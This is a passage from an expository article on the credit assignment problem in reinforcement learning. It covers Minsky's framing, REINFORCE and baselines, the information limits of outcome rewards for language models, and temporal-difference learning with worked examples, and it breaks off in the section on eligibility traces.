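# The credit assignment problem in self-improving learning systems

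## What the credit assignment problem is

A computer program learning to play checkers wins a game in which it made forty moves. To play better next time, it should repeat the moves that helped and drop the ones that did not, but the program learns only the result. Some of the moves may have decided the game, most of them probably made little difference, and one or two may have been blunders that the opponent failed to exploit. Credit assignment means working out how much each earlier decision, or each part of the system that made the decisions, contributed to the later success or failure. Marvin Minsky named the problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Some forty years later, he counted poor credit assignment among the reasons self-developing machines had stalled.

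The branch of machine learning that studies programs of this kind is reinforcement learning, and its vocabulary fits the checkers case. The *policy* is the rule by which the program chooses its next move from the position on the board. A *reward* is a number that scores what has happened. Here the program gets 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and it gets this only at the end, which makes it an *outcome reward*. One complete game is an *episode*, and the record of its positions, moves and rewards is a *trajectory*. The *return* at a given move is the total reward from that move onward, often with later reward counted for less. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

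$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

where $t$ is the number of the move, $T$ is the last move, $r_k$ is the reward that comes with move $k$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the time, between a decision and the feedback that bears on it. For the opening move of the won game the horizon is thirty-nine moves, and for the last move it is zero.

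In the won game, setting $\gamma = 1$ gives each of the forty moves a return of 1, including the blunders. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last move has a return of 1 and the first about 0.68, but only because the first came earlier. The learner needs to know what each move caused, but the return only measures what followed it. *Policy gradient* methods, a widely used family of algorithms, directly adjust the policy to increase the return. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that such methods raise the probability of whatever actions came before a reward, regardless of their effect on it. It compares this to a person who has won a baseball game and wonders whether to credit breakfast, practice or lucky socks. The criticism is fair for any single game. Over very many games, the socks are worn in defeats as often as in victories and their credit averages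 out, so the main problem is how many games this takes.

This problem would not arise if a teacher told the program the right move in each position. In supervised learning, a program trains on examples that come with correct answers, so it can compare its output with the answer and measure its error. A reward is instead an evaluation, as Barto (2019) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, and it can be given without knowing what the right action would have been. A film critic can pan a film without knowing how to improve it, and could even judge it by an audience's reactions without having seen it. Rewards therefore let a program learn things that nobody knows how to teach, but the program has to work out for itself what to change.

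### Credit across time and credit across parts

The checkers program faces two versions of the problem, which researchers usually treat separately. *Temporal credit assignment* means working out which of the forty moves mattered. *Structural credit assignment* means working out which parts of the program were responsible for a move. Suppose the program picks its moves by scoring positions, with one weight for the number of pieces, another for control of the centre and another for freedom of movement. Even if it knew that move 23 won the game, it would still have to find out which weights deserved the credit for choosing that move. *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (Tavakoli, 2021) defines the structural problem as sharing out credit for an action's outcome among the component structures or internal decisions that could have produced the action.

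The parts can be weights in a formula, rules, modules of a larger program or members of a team. Pignatelli and colleagues limit their survey to the temporal problem and leave out both neural-network weights and teams, which suggests how separate the literatures on the temporal and structural problems have become. The two problems are closely related mathematically. If we treat the forty moves as the work of forty players who each act once, the temporal problem becomes a structural problem about a team. The difference is that the moves have an order, so an early move affects the positions in which all the later ones are made, but later moves can't affect earlier positions.

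### Minsky's million decisions

Minsky's statement of the problem covered both versions. He observed that a game of chess or a newly written computer program has a definite criterion of success, but that every success or failure depends on a vast number of internal decisions. He asked, "How can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

He was building on a doubt that Allen Newell, another founder of the field, had raised in 1955 while thinking about how to build a chess-playing machine. Newell thought it extremely doubtful that the result of a whole game, "win, lose, or draw", held enough information to permit any learning in the time available, so each game would have to provide much more. He proposed breaking the problem into components and measuring success by individual goals. When the machine achieved a goal, it would strengthen the rules that had proposed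 the subgoals leading to it, and when it failed, it would weaken those rules. Other parts of the machine could learn from the same game. Each tactic the machine tried would test its rules for finding tactics, and each reply by the opponent would test its predictions of the opponent's moves. With more such mechanisms, the machine could learn more from each game.

Minsky agreed entirely, and he thought that many of his contemporaries did not see the matter as urgent, particularly those who worked on "self-organizing" systems and randomly connected neural networks. He asked them whether, if winning a chess game involved a million decisions, the machine could simply give each decision a millionth of the credit.

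His answer was that it sometimes could, in machines whose parts are sufficiently independent of one another. It is worth seeing why, because equal shares look hopeless at first sight. Suppose that the score of an episode is a plain sum,

$$R = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

where each $c_i$ depends on decision $i$ alone, and that the learner varies its decisions independently. After each episode it gives every decision the same share of $R$. In any one episode those shares are wrong. Over many episodes, though, the contributions of all the other decisions average out to the same amount whichever way decision $i$ went, and what remains is the difference that decision $i$ makes. Minsky described a device that works on this principle. Each of its units jitters one setting at random, watches whether the common output rises and falls in step, and slowly shifts the setting in the direction that seems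 to help. The number of trials such a method needs grows, roughly speaking, only in proportion to the number of settings.

The averages can mislead when decisions are not independent, because the value of one decision then depends on others. Suppose a program wins 50% of its games if it never sacrifices a piece, 90% if it sacrifices and then attacks, and 10% if it sacrifices and then plays quietly. A beginner that attacks after only one in four sacrifices will win 30% of the games in which it sacrifices ($0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1$). Equal credit therefore trains it to stop sacrificing, and once it has stopped, it will never learn to follow a sacrifice with an attack. If it had attacked after more than half of its sacrifices, the same rule would have trained it to keep sacrificing.

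Games, programs and plans are full of such dependencies, which is why Minsky added that machines simple enough to learn from equal shares of credit were correspondingly weak at solving problems. He cited a few such machines but offered no proof. He expected running times to become "fantastic" when decisions form hierarchies and learning steps are small enough to be safe. He blamed the same difficulty for the failure of Richard Friedberg's program-writing machine, which was designed to reward individual instructions for the success of whole programs. He concluded that for complex problems, designers would have to define success "in some rich local sense", so that a learner gets feedback long before the end. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did this at each move by comparing its quick evaluation of a position with the result of looking further ahead. A carefully graded series of training problems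 could reduce some of the remaining difficulty.

### Why the "baby machines" stalled

Minsky returned to the subject in *The Emotion Universe* (2002), a talk on the website Edge. He recalled several projects to build a "baby machine", a program that would learn and develop by itself until it became intelligent. He said that all of them had "only progressed to a certain point, and then became weaker or even deteriorated". He attributed this to the lack of adequate ways to represent the knowledge the machines were acquiring and the lack of good schemes for credit assignment, by which he meant learning the essentials of an experience rather than its incidental details.

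Minsky gave the example of finding a new way to handle a screwdriver so that the screw stays in line and does not fall out. Remembering the exact sequence of motions won't be enough, because next time the screw and your hand will be in different positions relative to each other. You need to learn something more abstract, perhaps a rule about which way to press. If you did ten different things before succeeding, you also have to decide which of them to remember. Older psychological theories simply reinforced whatever the animal did most recently. Minsky thought that this worked badly as problems grew more complex. He argued that a learner has to reinforce plans rather than actions, which requires some thinking about what it has done.

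The screwdriver example shows how closely the two causes are tied. Choosing among the ten things is credit assignment, while finding the right form to store the choice in is representation. But if a machine can store only sequences of motions, those are all it can give credit to, however well it divides the credit.

The talk is thin evidence because it names no projects and reports no measurements. *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft chapter of Minsky's book *The Emotion Machine*, is a little more specific. It cites work by Gary Drescher, Douglas Lenat, Kenneth Haase and Ray Solomonoff, among others, and it weights the causes differently. Minsky suspects that such systems usually stopped because they failed to develop good new ways to represent knowledge. He treats credit assignment as a further problem, and explains that it is easy to program a computer to learn new if-then rules, but one that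 does so recklessly will fill up with irrelevant information and get worse. He also notes that a change is more likely to harm a system the better it already works, and more likely to have serious side effects the more the system's parts interact.

So even on Minsky's account, a stall does not show that a self-improving system assigns credit badly. A fairer test would be to change only the credit assignment method and see whether the system gets past the point where it used to stop.

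Credit assignment is likely to be especially difficult in self-improvement for a further reason. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, imagined a child who stops trying to fill pails with sand and starts trying to learn better. Each better way to learn would lead to further ones, and the growth could compound. He asked why more people do not do this, and answered that the benefit "has a long delay". In reinforcement learning terms, decisions about how to learn have very long horizons. Their value shows only in what the learner goes on to learn with them, and by then many other events could equally explain the improvement.

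Minsky complained in 2002 that no one had yet designed and debugged a good architecture for credit assignment. There are now many candidates. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 on credit assignment in the training of language models (the systems behind chatbots), and counts 56 of them as core methods.

### Exploration and reward specification

A learner can fail to improve even when its credit assignment works. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists credit assignment as one of three classical problems that a reinforcement learner has to solve together, and describes it as attributing credit to the most causally relevant earlier decisions when feedback comes late. This requires feedback worth attributing, and getting that feedback is the problem of exploration. Tavakoli describes exploration as concerning a learner's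 ability to discover useful experiences, and credit assignment as concerning its ability to incorporate them.

A robot wanders through a building where the only reward lies behind a locked door, and the key is in a distant room. Pignatelli and colleagues use cases like this one to separate exploration from credit assignment. Until the robot has picked up the key and then happened to reach the door, it has no success to analyse, and even the best method of credit assignment would teach it nothing. Once it has got through the door, it has a trajectory of perhaps several hundred steps that ends in a reward, and it has to discover that picking up the key mattered and that circling a table did not. Minsky thought that reaching a first success was the more basic problem for simple trial-and-error methods. He wrote that people worried that a learner would settle on a minor peak of performance and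 miss a higher one, but that on really difficult problems the trouble usually lay in finding any significant peak at all.

In practice, each of the two problems makes the other worse. A robot that credits the table for its first success will make its next hundred attempts near the table, so its bad credit assignment leads to bad exploration. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) adds that exploration seldom leads to an improvement once a learner has found a good strategy, so the learner loses a lot if it fails to learn from one of these rare discoveries.

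Reward specification is the designer's problem of choosing what to reward. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* notes that a program can keep learning better strategies as it plays if victory earns a higher reward than defeat. The designer still has to choose that reward. Suppose the designer of the checkers program had instead rewarded it for every piece it captured. Better credit assignment would teach the program sooner which moves lead to captures, but even with perfect credit assignment it would fall into every trap an opponent baited with a piece.

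These last two problems overlap more than their definitions suggest, because one of the oldest ways to ease credit assignment is to add rewards, as with Newell's subgoals. A score for an intermediate step, or *process reward*, shortens the horizon, since the learner no longer has to wait until the end of the game to find out how a move went. But the designer can get each added score wrong. Having the machine create the rewards doesn't help much either. Minsky sketched a learner with an extra unit that would detect which signals tended to come before a reward and then issue its own rewards. He thought the scheme quite powerful in principle, but warned that the system's values might drift until they no longer served it.

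## Why one score for many decisions teaches slowly

Minsky's equal shares of credit can work when decisions contribute to the score independently, but learning this way takes many episodes. Suppose an episode consists of $T$ decisions, each between left and right. One option adds 1 to the final score and the other subtracts 1, but the learner does not know which. It begins by choosing at random and sees only the total after each episode.

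Let $d_i$ be $+1$ when the learner goes left in decision $i$ and $-1$ when it goes right, and let $w_i$ be $+1$ if left is the better option there and $-1$ if right is. The score $R$ is then the sum of all the products $w_i d_i$. To find out about decision $i$, the learner can multiply each episode's score by $d_i$ and average the results. Because $d_i^2 = 1$,

$$R\,d_i = w_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j d_j d_i$$

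The term $w_i$ is what the learner wants to know. The rest is noise from the other $T-1$ decisions, which averages out to zero but has a variance of $T-1$ in any one episode. After $N$ episodes, the average has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of $\sqrt{(T-1)/N}$. The effect itself has size 1, so for it to stand out by $z$ standard errors the learner needs

$$N \approx z^2\,T$$

With $z = 2$, the learner needs about 400 episodes for 100 decisions and 4 million episodes for a million decisions. The episodes also get longer, so the total number of decisions it makes grows with the square of $T$, from 40,000 to 4 trillion. Even then, it will be wrong about roughly 2% of the $T$ decisions.

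The same 400 episodes serve all 100 decisions at once. A learner that could replay an episode exactly, changing only one decision, would see the effect of that decision immediately, but few tasks allow this. Most of the slowness comes from the other 99 decisions, and a coarser score adds surprisingly little to it. If the learner sees only whether the total was above zero, it needs about 630 episodes instead of 400 (a factor of $\pi/2$).

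Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this kind of relationship in a task where they could set the horizon by hand. A neural network labelled a stream of handwritten digits and earned 1 for each correct label. The digits were independent of one another, so a label could affect only its own reward. The researchers then made the algorithm credit each label with later rewards as well, over an effective horizon $h$ that they varied from 1 to 256. All of this extra credit was noise. They calculated that the variance of the learning signal should be approximately

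$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \tfrac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

where $\Sigma$ is inherent in the task and $\Pi$ comes from imperfect credit assignment. The second part is zero at $h = 1$ and soon grows almost linearly. The number of labels the network needed to reach 99% accuracy did closely follow a straight line in $h$, though less closely for short horizons and large networks. The task is artificially easy in one respect, because independent digits leave nothing to explore.

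### When every decision must be right

Scoring an episode by a sum gives partial credit, so a learner that gets sixty decisions right scores better than one that gets fifty. If the episode instead succeeds only when all $T$ decisions are right, random choices succeed with probability $2^{-T}$, which is about one in a thousand for ten decisions, one in a million for twenty and one in $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

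*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a standard test of this kind. In a chain of states, one action moves the learner a step forward, the other ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. Each state added to the chain doubles the expected wait for the first success. Every action in a successful episode was right, so equal credit is exactly correct and the only difficulty is exploration.

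Better averaging doesn't help here either. Policy gradient methods follow the slope of the expected reward, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that on a similar chain this slope and many of the higher derivatives can be exponentially small in the length of the chain. Even a learner that calculated the slope exactly would get a slope close to zero while its policy was still very bad.

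A learner that starts out competent has much better odds. If it gets each decision right 99% of the time, it succeeds in 37% of its hundred-decision episodes. At 90% per decision, it succeeds in about one in 38,000. Andrej Karpathy worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse in OpenAI's early years. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the project had come far too early. An agent that presses keys at random hardly ever earns a reward. People now train such agents on top of language models, which already contain a good deal of knowledge about what to press.

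### The REINFORCE update

The multiply-and-average procedure of the first example is a special case of REINFORCE, a family of policy gradient algorithms that Williams (1992) presented in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that it chooses action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $R(\tau)$ for the score of a trajectory $\tau$. The learner wants to increase its expected score,

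$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the current policy. The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which to change the weights. Since the gradient of $\log p$ equals the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

This is an average over trajectories, which the learner can estimate by running episodes. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out, which means that the learner needs no model of how the world works. The update after one episode is

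$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. In words, the learner raises the log-probability of every action it took, in proportion to the return. If each decision in the first example has its own weight and starts at even odds, the update for decision $i$ comes to $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha R\,d_i$ under the usual way of turning weights into probabilities. This is the quantity that needed $z^2T$ episodes to show a clear effect.

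The derivation also shows that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible episodes is the true gradient. But Williams notes that even in a simple case with two actions, where the average step always favours the better one, the learner has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. A run of lucky rewards for the worse action can make the better one so rare that the learner stops trying it.

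Longer episodes make the estimate noisier in two ways. First, the return includes the effects of more decisions. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the effect of an action as confounded with the effects of past and future actions. Second, the sum of log-probability gradients gains a term at every step, and each term adds the randomness of another choice. This second source matters even when the reward is only pass or fail. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which studies language models that act over many steps, calculates that under its assumptions this part of the variance grows about linearly with episode length. Failed and unproductive actions count towards that length, so a less skilled agent gets a noisier signal than a more skilled one on the same task.

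When rewards arrive throughout an episode, the learner can remove some of the noise by leaving out of each action's return the rewards that came before it, since the action can't have affected them. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs that the variance then doesn't depend on the horizon if rewards are discounted, while the variance of plain REINFORCE grows polynomially with the horizon. This doesn't help with an outcome reward, because the only reward comes after every action.

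### What a baseline fixes

Suppose the hundred-decision game also gives every player a fixed bonus of 1,000 points. The bonus carries no information about any decision, but REINFORCE multiplies it into every update. The variance of the noise in each episode rises from a hundred to about a million, and the learner needs 4 million episodes instead of 400.

The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the return and use $R - b$ in the update. This leaves the estimate unbiased as long as $b$ does not depend on the action in question. The probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1, so

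$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

and the baseline's average contribution is zero. A running average of past scores will do. In the game with the bonus, it soon approaches 1,000 and brings the requirement back to about 400 episodes. In the training of language models, the mean score of several attempts at the same problem often serves as the baseline.

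For pass/fail rewards, the benefit of a baseline depends on the success rate $p$. If a single decision has little influence on the result, the noise is roughly proportional to the average of $(R-b)^2$. This average is $p$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)$ with a baseline of $p$. The baseline therefore cuts the number of episodes needed by a factor of ten at a success rate of 90%, and by a factor of two at 50%. It makes almost no difference at 1%, where hard tasks start.

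A constant baseline also treats every move in an episode the same. It removes the 1,000-point bonus but leaves the noise from the other 99 decisions. Williams reports that REINFORCE was generally slow even when it succeeded, and that the version for whole episodes was "especially slow". He found this unsurprising because that version spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past times. To do better, the learner needs a baseline that changes with the situation. Schulman and colleagues explain that the variance is close to its minimum when the learner replaces the return with the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turns out than the policy's average action in the same situation. The learner has to estimate the advantage.

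In the same interview, Karpathy illustrated the remaining fault with a language model that tries a maths problem a hundred times and reaches the right answer in three attempts. Training makes every token (a word or a piece of one) in those three attempts more likely, including the tokens in mistaken steps along the way. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would review the solution and work out which parts had gone well.

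Such errors average out over enough attempts, as with the baseball player's lucky socks, so training does make harmful mistakes rarer. But it doesn't consistently encourage or discourage unnecessary steps that do no harm, so these can persist indefinitely. Karpathy himself thinks reinforcement learning improves on imitating people because it can find solutions nobody would have demonstrated.

### Counting the bits in a result

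The slowness also shows up in a count of how much information a result can carry. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a learner succeeds with probability $p$, then a pass/fail result carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A result that the learner could have predicted tells it little.

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Episodes per bit |
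|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 | 88 |

The table shows why a very reliable system is as hard to improve as a very unreliable one. It also shows that no method can reliably settle the first example's 100 independent two-way choices in fewer than 100 pass/fail episodes, because that takes 100 bits and each episode gives at most one. The simple averaging method needs about 630 episodes, so a better use of the same results could reduce that by at most a factor of about six. Any larger reduction requires other information, such as prior knowledge of the task, what happened during the episode, or richer feedback. In on-policy distillation, for example, a teacher model scores every token the learner writes.

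Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) applied this kind of count to language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each prediction. Once it predicts text fairly well, the figure is more like 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model must write a whole solution before it gets a result. Ord noted that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per competition maths problem in its first version and about 23,000 in a later one, and he concluded that such training yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed that each attempt uses a million tokens, which would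 yield less than one bit per million. He estimated that the shift to reinforcement learning had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* offers some independent support for the count through experiments with small add-on sets of weights, which store much less than a full model. The company trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. It predicted that even its smallest add-on, with 3 million weights, would have ample room for what the model learned, and training this add-on did match training the full model. By the same count, all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, 5.3 million episodes, supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. In the LoRA experiments, what the model learned fit into a small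 space, as it should if Ord's ceiling is right, but the results do not show how close training comes to that ceiling.

### How few bits can teach a lot

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models' mathematics and programming, though it should have added almost nothing if only the number of bits mattered. Ord anticipated this objection. He pointed out that his figures are upper limits, that scores for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little. He suspected that the shortage of bits would make the improvement narrow, with models getting much better at the tasks they trained on and little better at others.

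*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, takes the point about value further. It argues that predicting text supplies a lot of information, but most of it is irrelevant to any particular task and can obscure the part that matters. The result of an attempt is a single bit, but it concerns exactly what the trainer wants. As evidence, the essay notes that a model improves less when it learns to imitate its own successful attempts token by token, although this supplies far more bits. The essay also acknowledges that a few relevant bits can adjust a model that is already close to succeeding but can't teach it a language from scratch.

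Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide a more controlled comparison in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a language model with about 7.6 billion weights and trained only 13 added numbers (26 bytes). With reinforcement learning, its accuracy on school-level maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. When they trained the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, it reached only 83%. Their explanation is that only the features of an answer that matter correlate with the reward, so repeated sampling separates them from the irrelevant ones. A worked solution doesn't show which features matter, so the model has to learn all of them.

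The fifteen-point gain probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. With a different training and testing set-up in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88% on the same problems, so some of the gain may come from changes in how it presents its answers. The earlier training of this family of models may also have included similar problems, according to the paper. This fits the view that reinforcement learning works best when the necessary change is small. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of bits, since the worked solutions did not come from the model itself.

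Another reply is that decisions recur. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, bogtog, suggested that one result might provide "a hundred 0.01 bit insights across 100 contexts" instead of one bit about one context. In the first example, suppose that ten of the hundred decisions involve the same habit, such as checking a calculation before going on, and that a single weight governs all ten. The learner then needs about 40 episodes, instead of 400, to find out whether the habit helps. If the habit is also useful in other tasks, evidence from those tasks counts too. The million tokens of a long attempt therefore involve far fewer than a million separate things to learn. Repetition helps least with a decision that comes up only once, such as choosing an unusual strategy for a particular project.

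Even a large inefficiency does not by itself make progress slow down as training grows. Suppose reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computation as some ideal method to reach any level of skill. On a graph of skill against the logarithm of computation, its curve lies four powers of ten to the right of the ideal one but has the same slope, so each further tenfold increase in computation brings the same improvement. Hilton and colleagues found something similar in their digit task. A longer horizon mostly shifted the relationship between the available computation and the best network size, and had little effect on its exponent.

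The slope changes if the inefficiency grows during training, as it can when episodes get longer. If a model's episodes lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps it has taken, total computation rises with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the computation allows only ten times as many steps. If skill rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of computation is then half what it would be with episodes of constant length.

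## Predicting the outcome before it arrives

A good checkers player can usually tell that a game has turned against her well before she loses it. A program that could predict the result from the position on the board could credit each move with the change in the prediction that followed, instead of spreading one final score over forty moves. If the predicted chance of winning drops from 60% to 30% after a move, that move was probably a blunder, even if the opponent later makes a mistake and loses.

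Arthur Samuel's checkers program was an early success of this idea. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that the program needed 8 to 10 hours of machine time to learn to play better than he did. It chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and scoring the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and their mobility. It then worked backwards from those positions to calculate a "backed-up" score for the current one, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest.

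At each turn, the program compared this backed-up score with the score its formula had given directly to the position at its previous turn. Samuel called the difference "delta". A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low, so the features that had counted in favour of that position needed more weight and those that had counted against it less. The program recorded how well the sign of each feature agreed with the sign of delta, and set the weights accordingly. Minsky thought the source of the learning signal was novel. Playing one or more whole games for each step of learning would have taken too long, but this program could learn something at every move.

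The same formula produced both scores, but the one from looking ahead can correct the other because, as Samuel pointed out, the formula's quality matters less the further ahead the program looks. For example, a position may look safe even though an exchange three moves later will lose a piece. If the program looks that far ahead, even a crude formula can detect the loss by counting pieces. If the formula's score for a position always matched the score from looking ahead, using the formula would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game.

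However, agreement alone is not enough, because a formula that scored every position the same would produce a delta of zero at every move and never change. Samuel guarded against this by fixing the weight for piece advantage himself. He also had two versions of the program play each other. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set the leading weight in Alpha's formula to zero. Final results therefore still decided which formula survived, but delta determined the adjustments after each move.

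### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, separated this way of learning from game playing and proved some of its properties. The learner keeps a *value function* $V(s)$, which is its prediction of the return from situation $s$ if it goes on following its current policy. The return at one step equals the reward there plus the discounted return from the next step, so correct values satisfy

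$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen. After each step, the learner calculates how far its predictions were from satisfying this equation. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It then moves the earlier prediction a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the later one:

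$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

When the episode ends, there is no more reward to predict, so the final situation has a value of zero. The simplest version of temporal-difference learning, TD(0), needs no model of the environment and can learn from a step as soon as the next situation appears.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. Rain raises her estimate of the total to 40 minutes, a clear highway lowers it to 35, a slow truck raises it to 40, and when she reaches her own street she expects 43, which turns out to be right. The changes are +10, −5, +5 and +3. They add up to 13 minutes, exactly the error in her first estimate. In general, if the value function stays fixed during an episode,

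$$Z_t - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\,\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $Z_t$ is the return. The TD errors divide the difference between the prediction and the result among the steps at which the prediction changed.

The same errors can train a policy. If the value function is correct, the average TD error after an action is the advantage of that action, so the learner can use $\delta_t$ in place of the whole-episode score in the REINFORCE update. A system built this way is called an *actor-critic*, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. Barto describes an early example from 1983 that learned to balance a pole. The only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell, but changes in the critic's predictions gave the actor an immediate evaluation of each movement.

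A good critic removes most of the noise that makes REINFORCE slow. In the earlier example, an episode has 100 independent decisions, each of which adds 1 to the final score or subtracts 1. A perfect critic that is given the choices so far would predict the sum of their contributions, because the remaining choices contribute zero on average. After each decision, its prediction would change by exactly that decision's contribution, so one episode would be enough to credit all 100.

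A critic that good would already show which options were better, and the learner has to train it on the same episodes. Considering the decisions together still helps. About 100 episodes give the learner 100 equations, enough to solve for the 100 unknown contributions exactly, whereas averaging over each decision separately takes about 400 episodes and still leaves some mistakes. The gain is usually larger when the same situations recur across many episodes, because what the learner finds out about a situation helps it judge every path that leads there.

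### A random walk by hand

Sutton's standard example has five states in a row, B to F, with exit A at the left end and exit G at the right. Every walk starts in D and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an exit. The reward is 1 at G and 0 at A. There are no actions, so the learner only has to predict the chance of finishing at G from each state. The correct predictions for B to F are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

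Suppose every prediction starts at 0.5, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. The first two walks both go D, E, F, G. The third goes D, E, F, E, D, C, B, A. The table compares TD(0) with a method that updates only after each walk ends, moving the prediction for every visited state halfway towards the result.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
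| TD(0), after walk 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| TD(0), after walk 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| TD(0), after walk 3 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.656 | 0.813 |
| Waiting, after walk 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Waiting, after walk 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Waiting, after walk 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

In the first walk, TD(0) changes nothing until the last step, because D, E and F all have the same prediction. The reward then gives an error of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and raises F to 0.75. In the second walk, the step from E to F gives an error of 0.25 and raises E to 0.625. Value has spread back by one state, and a third success would have taken it to D.

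The third walk visits F and then leaves by the left exit. The waiting method halves its prediction for F, even though five out of six walks that reach F finish at G. TD(0) lowers the prediction only from 0.875 to 0.813, because it updates F using the prediction for the next state, E, which was fairly high.

Three walks are too few to show which method is better, and these three happen to suit TD(0). Sutton compared the methods on 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went through each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, TD(0) had the lowest average error and waiting for the result had the highest. Waiting finds the predictions that best fit the results in the training set, but those results include luck that won't repeat itself. Sutton proved that TD(0) instead settles on the predictions that would be correct if each step's true probability matched its frequency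 in the training set.

He also gave an example from a game. A player knows from experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. She reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A method that waits for the result would rate the unfamiliar position as a winning one. TD(0) makes better use of what she knows by rating it as bad.

Barto compares TD errors to the activity of neurons that release dopamine in animals. In experiments by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, these neurons responded to a reward with a burst of activity only if the animal did not expect it. As the animal learned which cues came before the reward, the bursts moved to the earlier cues, much as TD errors move back along a sequence.

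### Choosing how far to look

TD(0) learned nothing about D or E from the first walk, though both were on the way to a success. Sutton's more general method, TD($\lambda$), also passes part of each error back to earlier states. It gives every state an *eligibility trace* $e(s)$, a number that records how recently the learner was there. At each step, the learner multiplies all the traces by $\gamma\lambda$, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and updates every state in proportion to its trace:

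$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,e(s)$$

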